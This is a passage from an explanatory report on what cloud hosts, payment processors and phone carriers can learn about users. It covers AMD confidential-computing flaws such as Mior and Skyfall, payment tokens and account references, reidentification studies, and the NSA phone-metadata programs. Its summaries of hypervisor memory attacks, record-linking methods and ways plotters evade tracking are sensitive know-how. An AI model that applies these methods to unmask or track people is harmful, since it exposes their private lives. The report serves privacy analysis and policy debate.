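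Mior sends the entries to a graphics card that the attacker controls. When the security processor reads them back for checking, the card can return the right values. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team could then read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious machine produced the attestation report of a harmless one. The researchers used one processor model and think two older generations may also be vulnerable.

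Skyfall reads data that a protected machine leaves in the processor's cache when the hypervisor deliberately makes the machine fail to start. The researchers recovered a disk encryption key in a test where they had changed the victim's software to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to step through the program.

AMD treats these as flaws to repair, unlike the physical attacks. It has released mitigations for StackWarp and accepted Staleus as in scope. Its main fixes for Mior and Skyfall date from August, and it scheduled the accompanying updates to server makers for November and December. The provider has to install these fixes, but the customer has some control because an attestation report also includes the firmware version. Bartock and colleagues suggest releasing keys only to machines with current firmware.

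That rule doesn't protect against a flaw the customer hasn't heard of. Schlüter and Shinde told AMD about Staleus in September 2025, and the paper came out 11 months later. An operator who found the flaw before then could have used it against customers who were checking everything correctly.

Most of these attacks are on AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's TDX, which has no separate security processor. But Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD for Fabricked partly because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented, which made them infeasible to analyze. Other researchers had already found software attacks on TDX in 2024.

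According to SecurityWeek, StackWarp is unlikely to be used outside a laboratory because it requires privileged control of the host server. This makes an attack by outside hackers less likely, but the provider already has that control. With confidential computing, the provider has to exploit a flaw to read memory, whereas on an ordinary machine it can use standard tools. Exploiting a flaw is active interference, and the exploit may stop working after the next update.

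### How much cloud work is confidential

Surveys of confidential computing measure how many organizations use it, not how much of their computing work relies on it. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC. Eighteen percent said their organization used confidential computing in production, and another 57 percent were testing it. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for companies in general, because every respondent worked with confidential or regulated data weekly. An industry group that promotes the technology paid for the study.

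*Virtual Machines, Agentic AI and the Mix of Workloads* (Lawson, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 492 practitioners, in which 12 percent used confidential computing for AI work and 26 percent planned to in the coming year. An organization counts as a user even if it runs only one confidential machine among thousands, so the share of all cloud work that runs this way is probably well below either survey's figure for current use.

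Customers who use confidential computing may not get its full protection. In the IDC survey, 84.5 percent of respondents named checking the chain of attestations as a key challenge, the most common answer. Only 21 percent named slower performance. A customer who skips the check still gets encrypted memory if the provider is honest, but has no way to tell whether the provider is honest.

### Homomorphic encryption

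With homomorphic encryption, a server that receives the ciphertexts of 3 and 4 can compute a ciphertext of 7 without learning any of the three numbers. The customer decrypts the result on their own machine. Because the secrecy depends on mathematics rather than on a chip, a device on the memory bus or a malicious hypervisor would not expose the data. The provider would still see who the customer is and when the work runs, and the customer would need a separate method to check that the server did the right calculation.

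The obstacle to computing on encrypted data is speed. Estimates put it at about a thousand to a million times slower on ordinary processors than the same work on readable data, depending on the task, and the encrypted data is also much larger than the original. Schneier calls such methods expensive and esoteric, but they are practical for small, fixed jobs. Since 2024, for example, iPhones have been able to look up an unknown caller by sending the number to a server in encrypted form. The server searches its directory and returns an encrypted answer without learning who called.

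## Tokenization: what a payment processor sees

A payment processor has to read most of the details of a purchase, so tokenization, the card industry's main protection, covers only the card number. It replaces the number with a token, a substitute value that only a designated party can map back to the original.

### One payment from phone to bank

Suppose Alice adds a credit card to the wallet app on her phone and later uses it to buy medicine at a pharmacy. Her bank, the issuer, gave her the card and decides whether to approve each payment. The pharmacy is the merchant, and its acquirer is the bank or payment company that collects the money for it. A gateway passes the pharmacy's payment requests to the acquirer, which may hire a separate processor to run its computers. Some firms, such as Stripe, act as both gateway and processor. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects acquirers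 to issuers. A token service provider, usually the card network itself, creates the tokens and keeps the table that maps them to card numbers.

EMVCo's *EMV Payment Tokenisation A Guide to Use Cases* (2023) describes how a card added to a phone wallet gets a token. EMVCo is a standards company owned by the large card networks. When Alice adds her card, the app sends the card number to the wallet provider, such as Apple or Google, which forwards it to the token service provider. The token service provider asks Alice's bank to confirm that the request is hers. If the bank agrees, the token service provider creates a token and returns it to the wallet provider. The app then stores the token on the phone, typically in a protected chip, and Alice may never learn that it exists.

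At the pharmacy, the phone gives the terminal the token and a cryptogram, a code valid only for this payment. The pharmacy sends both through its gateway to the processor, which passes them to the card network. The token service provider looks up the card number, and the network sends it to Alice's bank. The bank approves the payment, and its reply returns along the same path, with the token again in place of the card number.

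| Party | Sees the card number | Sees the token | Can map one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | When Alice adds the card | Yes | Only if it keeps the card number |
| Pharmacy | No | Yes | No |
| Gateway | No | Yes | No |
| Acquirer or processor | No | Yes | No |
| Card network and token service provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issuer | Yes | Usually | Yes, for its own cards |

A thief who copies the token from the pharmacy's records can do little with it. The token works only for in-person payments, and each payment needs a new cryptogram from Alice's phone. If the thief tries to use the token on a website, the token service provider can detect that the payment isn't in person and refuse it.

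If Alice uses her plastic card instead, the terminal receives the real card number. Many merchants protect it with point-to-point encryption, for which the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the card industry's security rules, publishes a standard. The council's *Securing Account Data with the PCI Point-to-Point Encryption Standard v3* (2020) explains that the terminal encrypts the card data when it accepts the card, and that the data stays unreadable until it reaches a secure decryption environment. The processor or a company working for it usually runs that environment. Point-to-point encryption therefore hides the card number from the pharmacy and any carrier on the way, but not from the processor.

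The processor may then send the pharmacy a different token for refunds and repeat charges. EMVCo notes that such tokens can exist alongside the kind on Alice's phone. Because the processor created this token, it can also map it back to the card number. Similarly, when Alice types her card number into a payment form that Stripe supplies for a merchant's website, Stripe receives the number and gives the merchant a token that Stripe can map back to it.

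### What the authorization message contains

The processor's request to the bank commonly follows ISO 8583, an international standard for card messages. The table shows the main fields of such a message for Alice's phone payment, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | 0100 | Request to authorize a payment |
| Account number | Token ending in 2206 | Stands for Alice's card number |
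| Processing code | 000000 | Purchase |
| Amount | 000000004260 | $42.60 |
| Local date and time | 1204, 174205 | December 4, 5:42:05 p.m. |
| Merchant category code | 5912 | Drugstore or pharmacy |
| Entry mode | 071 | Contactless |
| Terminal number | 00000007 | The checkout counter Alice used |
| Merchant number | 000000000518203 | The pharmacy's account with its acquirer |
| Merchant name and place | HILL ST PHARMACY BOSTON | Where Alice was |
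| Currency | 840 | US dollars |
| Chip data | Cryptogram and related values | Proof that Alice's phone took part |

Tokenization replaces the account number and its expiration date. The processor can still read the other fields. It uses some to route the message and others to calculate fees, which vary with the type of merchant.

The processor also uses this data to look for fraud. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) describes two systems that do this. Radar, Stripe's fraud tool, uses signals including payment history, location, unusual behavior and device fingerprints, which are sets of technical details that tell one phone or computer from another. Visa's system takes less than a tenth of a second to check a payment for signs such as a burst of purchases or a merchant in an unexpected place. Tokens don't prevent this, because Alice's phone presents the same token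 each time, so the processor can count her purchases without knowing her card number. For an online purchase, the merchant often also sends her email address, IP address and delivery address.

The message usually contains the total but not the items, so the processor can't tell whether Alice spent her $42.60 on cough syrup or pregnancy tests, although the pharmacy's records would show it. But merchants that accept corporate and government purchasing cards can send a description, quantity and price for each item, often in return for lower fees. Airlines may attach an itinerary, and hotels may include the length of a stay. Some processors, such as Square, also supply the software that runs the checkout counter, so they have the item list. And if Alice disputes the charge, the pharmacy may submit an itemized receipt as evidence.

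EMVCo says payment tokens are meant to reduce the risk from stolen or misused card numbers. They do reduce that risk, but their designers did not intend them to hide purchases from processors.

### The Payment Account Reference

One account can have many tokens. Alice's phone has one and her watch another. Merchants can request tokens too, according to the Boston Fed's *Evolution of payment tokenization*, so an online shop that saves her card may have a third. With the number on her plastic card, these could make her look like four customers. The Secure Technology Alliance (2018), an industry group, notes that this caused trouble for loyalty programs that had recognized customers by card number.

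EMVCo's solution is the Payment Account Reference, or PAR, a value that all the tokens for one card number share. According to Mastercard's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry*, a PAR has 29 characters. The first four identify the organization that assigned it, and the other 25 are random. Nobody can pay with a PAR or calculate the card number from it. A phone can pass the PAR to the terminal along with the token. Registered merchants, acquirers and processors can also get the PAR by sending Mastercard a token or card number.

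Visa advertises the PAR as "re-enabling monitoring and tracking of all activity" on an account, and says one PAR lasts for the life of the account. The intended uses include fraud screening, money laundering checks, and public transport fares. The PAR also lets a processor link Alice's phone payment at the pharmacy to a plastic-card payment at a clinic. If she once entered her name when using the same card on a website, the processor can attach her name to the whole history.

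The payment account reference (PAR) has limits as a way to follow a person. If Alice has cards from two banks, each card has its own PAR. A processor also sees only the payments it handles, which may be a small part of her spending. The card network sees every payment on her card that passes through it, whichever processor the merchant uses.

### Picking one person out of payment records

Someone who steals a processor's tokenized records gets no card numbers, but may still be able to work out whose purchases they are. The best-known evidence is *Unique in the shopping mall*, which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2015. The paper used three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in an unnamed developed country. The records had no names or account numbers. Each purchase showed the shop, day and price, and all purchases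 on one card carried the same random identification number, as the MIT Media Lab explains. A token links a card's purchases in the same way.

The researchers picked a few of a person's purchases at random and counted how many people in the data had bought from the same shops on the same days. If only one person matched, they called that person "reidentified". In their example, someone knows that Scott went to a bakery on September 23 and a restaurant on September 24. Only one card in the data fits, so that person can now see all of Scott's other purchases in the data.

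Four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of people. Knowing the approximate price of each purchase, such as between $5 and $16 for a purchase of $15.13, raised that share by 22 percent on average. Women and people with high incomes were somewhat easier to single out. They differed most from men and people with lower incomes in how they divided their time among shops, but the study did not establish whether that was the reason.

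The researchers then blurred the data by grouping shops into clusters of 350, replacing each day with a 15-day period, and keeping only approximate prices. Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15 percent of people, but ten singled out more than 80 percent. They concluded that blurring gives little protection against someone who knows a few more purchases.

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) reject that conclusion in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*. *Science* published their argument as a technical comment in 2016. They point out that the data probably covered only part of the country's population, so a person whose record is unique among the 1.1 million might match someone outside the dataset. To learn the person's name, an attacker would also have to link the record to a source that includes names, such as an electoral roll.

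Sánchez and colleagues also call the blurring naive, because it used fixed ranges and treated place, time and price separately. An older method, k-anonymity, groups similar records and blurs each group until every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. An attacker who knows all the blurred details then has at most a 1-in-k chance of choosing the right record. They tested this on synthetic data modeled on the records of nearly 4 million patients in California hospitals. Before the data was blurred, an attacker who knew all of a patient's identifying details could single out 75 percent of patients. Afterward the attacker could single out none with certainty, and for k = 2 the data kept more detail than under the safest naive method.

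de Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall*, replied that the synthetic hospital data bore no resemblance to modern data with many details per person, and that k-anonymity fails on such data. They concluded that removing identifying details should not be a basis for policy.

The objection about population size is correct, but it doesn't change the result much. Suppose the country had five times as many cardholders with similar habits. Someone would remain unique only if none of the five groups contained a match, so at least 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, would still be unique after four purchases. More purchases would raise that share. In the original data, seven purchases were enough to single out everyone the researchers considered.

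The reply's argument about k-anonymity is the stronger one for payment records. A hospital record contains a limited set of details that an outsider might know, but an acquaintance could know about any of a hundred purchases in a payment history. All hundred would therefore have to match someone else's, and making them match would remove most of the detail that makes the data useful. Two of the critics, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, have since become more doubtful about such methods. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) examines the k-anonymity family and its main rival, differential privacy, and finds that the main models may fail to protect people adequately because of problems in their definitions.

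Connecting a record to a name can be easy when people post about their movements. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes travel-card records from Melbourne, released without names. The researchers found the card of Anthony Carbines, a state politician, using three of his tweets about being at particular stations. He had a special card for members of parliament, but the paper shows that the tweets would have identified an ordinary card too.

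So a leak of tokenized payment records can expose a person's purchases even though it exposes no card numbers. How much it exposes depends on where the leak happens. A token that works at only one shop connects only the purchases at that shop, while a processor's records may cover thousands of shops, and PARs would connect the tokens. The processor can't protect its working records by making them less precise, because it needs the exact amount and time to settle each payment. The processor rarely has to work out which purchases belong together or who made them, since it already has the token or PAR that links them, and often a name from an online checkout.

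### Models trained on payment histories

Payment companies have recently begun to train foundation models on these histories. A foundation model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and its owner then adapts it to several tasks. The results below are the companies' own figures.

Stripe announced its Payments Foundation Model in 2025 and said it had trained the model on tens of billions of transactions. Its first reported success was against card testing, in which criminals make many small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe said its detection rate for such attacks on large businesses rose by 64 percent. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* reports that the rate rose from 59 to 97 percent, which is a relative increase of 64 percent. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how many legitimate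 payments the model flagged by mistake.

Mastercard described a similar model in March 2026. It was training the model on billions of anonymized transactions, and planned to expand to hundreds of billions and add data such as merchants' locations. TechInformed's *Mastercard builds a payments AI model* notes that the company expects to use the model across several products, whereas its earlier AI tools dealt only with particular risks. Mastercard claimed that one of those tools, announced in 2024, improved fraud detection by an average of 20 percent and reduced false alarms by more than 85 percent. "Anonymized" probably means the data has no names or card numbers. If the records still show which purchases belong to the same card, the findings of *Unique in the shopping mall* apply to them.

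Visa's researchers have published the most detail. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a sample of about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders, made between September 2020 and November 2022. Visa handles more than 300 billion transactions a year, so the sample was roughly 1 percent of its traffic over a period of that length. The researchers sorted the transactions by card and trained the model to predict each cardholder's next purchase from the earlier ones. They gave it 21 details about each transaction but don't name them because the project is sensitive.

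In a month of data held out for testing, the model's first guess for the next merchant was right 14 percent of the time. This is far better than chance among Visa's more than 150 million merchants, though people often return to the same shops, which makes some purchases easy to predict. The model guessed the type of merchant correctly 43 percent of the time. It also detected abnormal transactions 111 percent better than Visa's existing system, on an undisclosed internal measure. All these tests used past data, and Visa was still working toward full deployment.

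The model can also condense a cardholder's history into a list of numbers that other programs can use without access to the transactions. When Yeh and colleagues fed these lists to a program that recommends merchants, it performed roughly twice as well as a version trained only for that task. A card network can therefore predict what people will buy from the records it needs to authorize payments. It can do this by passive observation, and tokens don't prevent it because the network can map them all to the same account.

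Visa's model improved steadily with more data but gained less and less from being made larger. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a similar limit in PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. One of PRAGMA's tasks was to predict whether a subscription payment would repeat the following month. Pre-training improved the predictions only modestly, and a model a hundred times larger did hardly any better.

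## How much intelligence metadata gives on its own

Metadata is good evidence of a person's identity and contacts, and of their movements if it includes locations, but it is weak evidence of their intentions. Visa's model can predict what a cardholder will buy next without reading any messages. Phone records are a better test of what metadata reveals, because researchers have checked their guesses against facts about real callers, and the US government spent years searching such records for terrorists.

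### Putting names to phone numbers

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University ran the best-known experiment on phone metadata and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. From November 2013, they recruited volunteers to install MetaPhone, an Android app that copied the phone's call and text logs. Each entry gave the other party's number, the time, the direction and the length, but not the content of the call or text. Volunteers also needed a Facebook account, which the researchers used to confirm that they were adults and to check guesses about their city, religion and relationships. The study had 823 participants, according to Vaas's *Basic phone logs can reveal intimate details, study finds* (2016). They supplied records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists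 show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016).

The government stressed that the phone records it collected came without subscribers' names. The Stanford team tested how much protection that gave. An early post, *MetaPhone* (2013), reports that they looked up 5,000 numbers from the logs in three free directories (Yelp, Google Places and Facebook) and matched 27.1 percent. They then searched Google for 100 randomly chosen numbers and identified the owners of 60 in under an hour. Adding the directories and Intelius, a cheap people-search service, raised the total to 91.

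In the final paper, automated searches identified about a third of the numbers, as Boing Boing (2016) reports. Adding manual searches and Intelius raised the share to 82 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). A carrier has its own customers' account details, so it needs such searches only to identify customers of other carriers. Anyone who obtains the records without the account details needs the searches too.

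### Recognizing people by their calling habits

A company that keeps or shares phone records may replace the numbers with random codes and change the codes from time to time. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (2022), Creţu, Monti and colleagues tested whether someone could still recognize a person after the codes changed. They used 35 weeks of records on 43,606 subscribers of one carrier.

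Their program summarized each person's week with statistics, such as the number of contacts and the usual time between calls, and did the same for the people they called. A neural network turned these statistics into a list of numbers, the person's profile. The researchers trained the network to give similar profiles to two weeks from the same person and dissimilar profiles to weeks from different people. To identify someone, the program compared the profile from one known week with those of all the subscribers and picked the closest.

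| What the program could use | Right person ranked first, after 1 week | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| Those, plus their contacts' calls and texts | 52.4% | 24.3% |

Random guessing would succeed about once in 43,606 tries. When the program also had the contacts' activity, it ranked the right person among its top ten candidates 77 percent of the time. Its success rate rose from 52 to 66 percent when it had sixteen weeks of known activity instead of one. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests the program was recognizing people's weekly routines.

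The program couldn't tell whether two people had the same friends, because the codes for the friends changed too. A carrier sees the real numbers, so if a customer throws away a phone and buys another, the carrier can look for a new phone that calls the same people. The experiment therefore probably understates what a carrier could do.

The experiment was also easier than real life because the person was always in the dataset. An analyst searching a whole country for the owner of a discarded phone can't be sure of that, so the program must also be able to report that nobody matches. When Creţu and colleagues used the program to test whether two profiles belonged to the same person, it accepted 99 percent of the true pairs and 5 percent of the false ones. At that setting, about 2,200 other subscribers would wrongly match any given target. Accuracy fell only slowly as they enlarged the dataset,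 but a national carrier has far more customers, in the tens of millions.

### Contacts and hops

Contact chaining starts with one phone number, called the seed, and lists every number that has been in touch with it. Those numbers are one hop from the seed, and their contacts are two hops away. If everyone had 158 contacts and none overlapped, two hops would reach about 25,000 people.

Mayer and colleagues estimated that an analyst starting from one phone number could reach roughly 25,000 subscribers with two hops and 18 months of records, even after excluding very widely called numbers. Until 2013 the rules allowed three hops and five years of records. Mayer and colleagues estimated that those rules gave analysts legal access to the records of most Americans.

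Much of this reach comes from numbers that many people call. In another *MetaPhone* (2013) post, the Stanford team notes that only one pair of participants had ever called each other, yet T-Mobile's voicemail number alone connected 17.5 percent of participants. T-Mobile had more than 45 million subscribers, so one call to voicemail could put a suspect two hops away from tens of millions of people. Stanford CIS's *Your call and text records are far more revealing than you think* quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying that intuitions about "two hops" are "wildly inaccurate" on modern phone networks.

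Later figures from the National Security Agency (NSA), which ran the government's phone-records programs, support him. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) calculates that in 2018 the agency collected records on more than 19 million phone numbers from at most about 40 targets. That is an average of at least 484,313 numbers per target, or 19 times the Stanford estimate, though robocalls probably inflate it. Facebook data spread in a similar way. *Detrimental Network Effects in Privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2018) models how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got 68 million profiles through 270,000 accounts, or about 250 profiles per account.

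Most people on such a list have nothing to do with the seed, so the analyst still has to find the relationships that matter, and counting calls helps. *MetaPhone* (2013), a post on romantic relationships, reports that among participants with a partner, the partner was the most-called number for over 60 percent and the most-texted number for over 70 percent. It was harder to tell whether someone had a partner at all. The final paper reports accuracies above 50 percent both for identifying the partner and for telling whether there was one. That is impressive for picking one number out of hundreds, but it may be little better than chance for a yes-or-no question.

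### Where people go

The MetaPhone logs contained no locations, so the Stanford team inferred where participants lived from their calls. They identified the businesses each participant had called, assumed that most were close to home, and used the middle of the largest cluster as their estimate. It matched the city on the participant's Facebook profile 57 percent of the time.

A mobile carrier can learn much more from its records of which cells a phone used. Creţu and colleagues cite 2013 research in which four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of people in location data. The places where a phone is at night and during working hours also tend to reveal its owner's home and job. In one test on volunteers, a program that clustered cell records came within three miles of such places for 88 percent of them.

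People's movement habits change slowly. *Expanding the attack surface*, a 2022 paper on recognizing people from location records, estimates that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for each week between the known records and the anonymous ones. So an analyst who knew a person's movements in spring could often still identify that person in anonymous records from summer.

Calls can also hint at meetings. Calabrese, Smoreda and colleagues (2011) found in *Interplay between Telecommunications and Face-to-Face Interactions* that more than 90 percent of people who had called each other had also used the same cell tower at some point. Close to 70 percent of those who called each other at least monthly had used the same tower at the same time. Many of these calls came just before the two phones appeared on the same tower, which suggests the callers were arranging to meet. But each cell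 covers a large area, so two phones using the same tower is weak evidence of a meeting unless it happens repeatedly or somewhere unusual.

### Illness, guns and plans

In 2014 Mayer and Mutchler posted preliminary results on what 546 participants' call metadata revealed about their private lives. They matched the phone numbers to businesses and labeled the sensitive ones. Fifty-seven percent of participants had called or been called by a health service, 30 percent a pharmacy, 8 percent a religious organization and 7 percent a firearms dealer or repair shop.

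The researchers could check one kind of guess, participants' religion, against Facebook profiles. They assumed that each participant belonged to the religion whose organizations they called most, and were right for 11 of the 15 people whose profiles gave a clear answer. With so few people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 92 percent. The post doesn't compare this result with guessing the most common religion for everyone.

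Patterns of calls were more revealing. One participant talked at length with cardiologists, exchanged calls with a laboratory and a pharmacy, and called a reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another repeatedly called a dealer in AR semiautomatic rifles and spoke at length with customer service at a company that makes them. Mayer and Mutchler confirmed the heart condition and the gun ownership using public sources.

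They did not confirm three other cases because they thought the topics were too sensitive to ask about. One participant had called neurologists and a hotline for a drug used only for multiple sclerosis. Another had called a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop, all within three weeks. The third had a long early-morning call with her sister and called Planned Parenthood several times over the following weeks.

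Vaas presents the hydroponics caller as someone planning to grow cannabis and the Planned Parenthood caller as pregnant. Both guesses are plausible, but the first caller might have been growing tomatoes and changing the locks, and Planned Parenthood also provides contraception and cancer screening. The guess about multiple sclerosis is much more likely to be right, because hardly anyone else has a reason to call that hotline. An observer can infer an illness or a possession from a call to a specialized number, but usually has to piece together a plan from calls that each have an innocent explanation.

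Mayer and Mutchler also picked these five cases because they were striking. They did not apply a rule to everyone and count its mistakes, so the cases don't show how often such guesses are wrong. In the final paper, the Stanford team acknowledged that their sample was small and unrepresentative, and that Facebook profiles gave them only a limited way to check their results. They called their machine-learning methods "relatively rudimentary", so a phone company or an intelligence agency could probably infer more.

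### Felten's argument that metadata can beat content

In 2013, the American Civil Liberties Union sued over the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who gave evidence for the group, argued in *Declaration of Professor Edward W Felten* (2013) that metadata trails "often yield information more easily" than the content of communications does. He also called metadata an extraordinarily valuable tool and did not oppose all use of it.

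Metadata is "often a proxy for content", according to a passage quoted by Techdirt (2013). If someone calls a suicide hotline, an observer knows the subject without a recording. This is true of numbers with a single purpose, but most numbers aren't like that. A call to a brother, for example, could be about anything. In the 2014 Stanford data, only 18 percent of the numbers that participants contacted matched a business directory.

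Felten also argued that phone records are easy for a computer to process. Slaw's *Affidavit on the Power of Metadata* (2013) summarizes his comparison of these records with the content of calls. Every call record has the same fields, so a program can sort and combine billions of them. Conversations come in many languages, with slang, accents and small talk, and automatic transcription was still difficult and prone to errors. The government's own brief, which Felten (2013) quotes in a second declaration, called telephone metadata "standardized and inter-connected". In the same declaration, he argued that phone numbers are easy to match with names, and the Stanford results support this.

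His point about speech is now out of date. Computers can transcribe and translate ordinary conversation cheaply, and language models can search the text for a subject whatever words the speakers use. The amount of data is also less of an obstacle. A call record takes up about 50 bytes. A compressed recording of a three-minute call takes up about 3,600 times as much (180,000 bytes), but a transcript takes up only about 54 times as much (2,700 bytes).

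Felten testified to the Senate that, "given limited analytical resources", analyzing metadata is often a far more powerful strategy than analyzing content. Now that language models can analyze text, an operator with readable content, such as a carrier with text messages in its message center, has much less reason to ignore that content. If someone texts a friend the time and place of a robbery, a language model can find the message, while the metadata shows only that the two were in touch.

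Metadata is still more often available than content. A carrier has billing records of last year's calls but normally no recordings. End-to-end encryption also hides content from the operator but leaves much of the metadata visible, so automated reading gains the operator nothing there. Language models can also make metadata more useful. Mayer and Mutchler looked up ambiguous businesses on Google by hand, which a model could do for millions of numbers.

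The courts did not settle the factual question. In December 2013, a district judge ruled in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* that the program was lawful and dismissed fears about sensitive inferences as a "parade of horribles". An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2015, holding that Congress had never authorized the program.

### What the government's phone-records programs found

The NSA's phone records program was the largest practical test of these ideas. Certain American phone companies gave the agency nearly all their call records under a secret court order, renewed about every 90 days. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, reviewed the program with access to classified information. According to the official summary in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), the aim was to identify communications among known and unknown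 terrorism suspects.

In January 2014 the Board reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and that it knew of no case in which the program had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A month earlier, President Obama's review group had similarly concluded that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute.

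The Board did find some uses for the records. They gave investigators extra leads on the contacts of known suspects, though these leads largely duplicated what the FBI had learned in other ways. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection, which saved investigators from chasing false leads.

Officials had argued that the bulk metadata program would have prevented the September 11 attacks, because one of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, called a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* reports that the Board rejected this claim. American agencies already knew about al-Mihdhar and the safe house but had failed to share what they knew. They could also have requested the records of the Yemeni number without collecting everyone else's.

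Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Under the successor program, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two hops of an approved number. The PCLOB reported in 2020 that the program cost more than $100 million over three years. The companies had created the records for their own business use, and errors kept recurring despite the agency's efforts to fix them. The NSA stopped using the program in early 2019.

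The successor program led to only 15 intelligence reports, according to the PCLOB document, and only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, and after the other, it opened a foreign intelligence investigation. The program cost at least $50 million for each report with new information.

### The defenders' replies

*Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* reports that the Board's 2014 members split three to two on the program's value. The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the majority had judged the program too narrowly by looking for plots it had stopped. After an attack abroad, officials urgently want to know whether the attackers had contacts in the United States, and the dissenters were right that a quick "no" is useful. But investigators can often get the same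 answer by asking phone companies about the attackers' numbers, without holding everyone else's records in advance.

Bamzai and Nitze, who joined the Board later, didn't expect metadata to produce as many reports as content, and they blamed the successor program's poor results partly on changes in technology. That explanation is fair, but it implies that call records had become less useful. The British government has made stronger claims for its own bulk phone data, which it credits with uncovering members of terrorist networks unknown to its agencies. The evidence for those cases is largely secret, so outsiders can't tell whether narrower requests would have found the same people.

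The American reports are stronger evidence against collecting everyone's phone records than against the value of metadata in general. The FBI found most of the successor program's reports redundant, partly because it had other sources on the same suspects, including phone records it had requested individually.

### Known targets and unknown plotters

In these programs, metadata was most useful when investigators already had a name, a number or an event to start from. In Milan in 2003, for example, a CIA team kidnapped the Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar. Italian police knew when and where he had disappeared, so they searched for phones that had been active near the spot and in contact with each other. They traced those phones to hotels and identified many of the team. An Italian court later convicted more than 20 Americans in their absence.

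The same police could not have found the team by searching all of Milan's phone records for kidnappers a week before the crime. Nobody knew which pattern to look for, and small groups of people call each other near street corners every day, so the team's calls would not have stood out.

The rarity of plotters makes a blind search even harder, as it does with traffic analysis. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of plotters and only 1 percent of everyone else, far better than anyone has demonstrated. The numbers of plotters in the table are invented.

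| Who the program searches | People | Plotters among them | Plotters flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suspect's direct contacts | 158 | 2 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Everyone within two hops | 25,000 | 5 | 4 or 5 | About 250 |
| A whole country | 300 million | 1,000 | 900 | About 3 million |

Investigators can interview four people or watch them for a week, but they can't do that with three million. Better software would shorten the list, but terrorist plots are so rare that developers have few examples to train it on, and future plotters may behave differently. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that machine learning has inherent limits when governments use it for mass surveillance. It also argues that restricting the software to metadata doesn't make such a search harmless, because pattern recognition can recover much of what the content would have revealed.

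Former officials have made claims about metadata that seem to contradict this record. Vaas quotes Stewart Baker, once the NSA's general counsel, as saying, "If you have enough metadata, you don't really need content." Vaas also quotes Michael Hayden, who directed both the NSA and the CIA, who agreed and added, "We kill people based on metadata." Hayden was describing operations abroad, and went on to say that the government did not use Americans' phone records that way. His remark shows that officials trusted metadata enough to kill based on it, but it is not evidence of how often they were right. A drone crew can use a phone's location to aim, but someone other than the target may be carrying the phone.

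### How people who expect surveillance change their behavior

Unlike the volunteers who installed the Stanford study's app, plotters try to hide their activity. In 2014 *The Intercept* reported that Taliban leaders who knew about phone tracking collected their SIM cards at meetings, mixed them in a bag and handed them out at random. The records for each card were still accurate, but they now described a different person.

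Some people stop using phones to avoid creating metadata. Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, and he sent messages by courier. The CIA found the compound in 2010 by tracking down the courier. The lack of a phone or internet connection then made the agency more suspicious, because it was odd for such a large and expensive house. Avoiding metadata completely is slow and conspicuous, and it fails if one contact is careless.

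Disposable phones are a cheaper precaution, but the carrier can often link a new phone to the old one by its contacts and locations. To prevent this, everyone in the group has to change phones at the same time and keep the new ones away from the old, which few people manage for long. Landau's *Categorizing Uses of Communications Metadata* finds that attacks using metadata are multiplying much faster than users can protect themselves, because most defenses work against only one kind of attack.

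The simplest change a customer can make is to switch to an encrypted messaging app, as millions of people have done for ordinary reasons. The carrier can then no longer see whom the customer calls through the app. The company that runs the app has that information instead, and some companies, such as WhatsApp, keep more of it than others, such as Signal.

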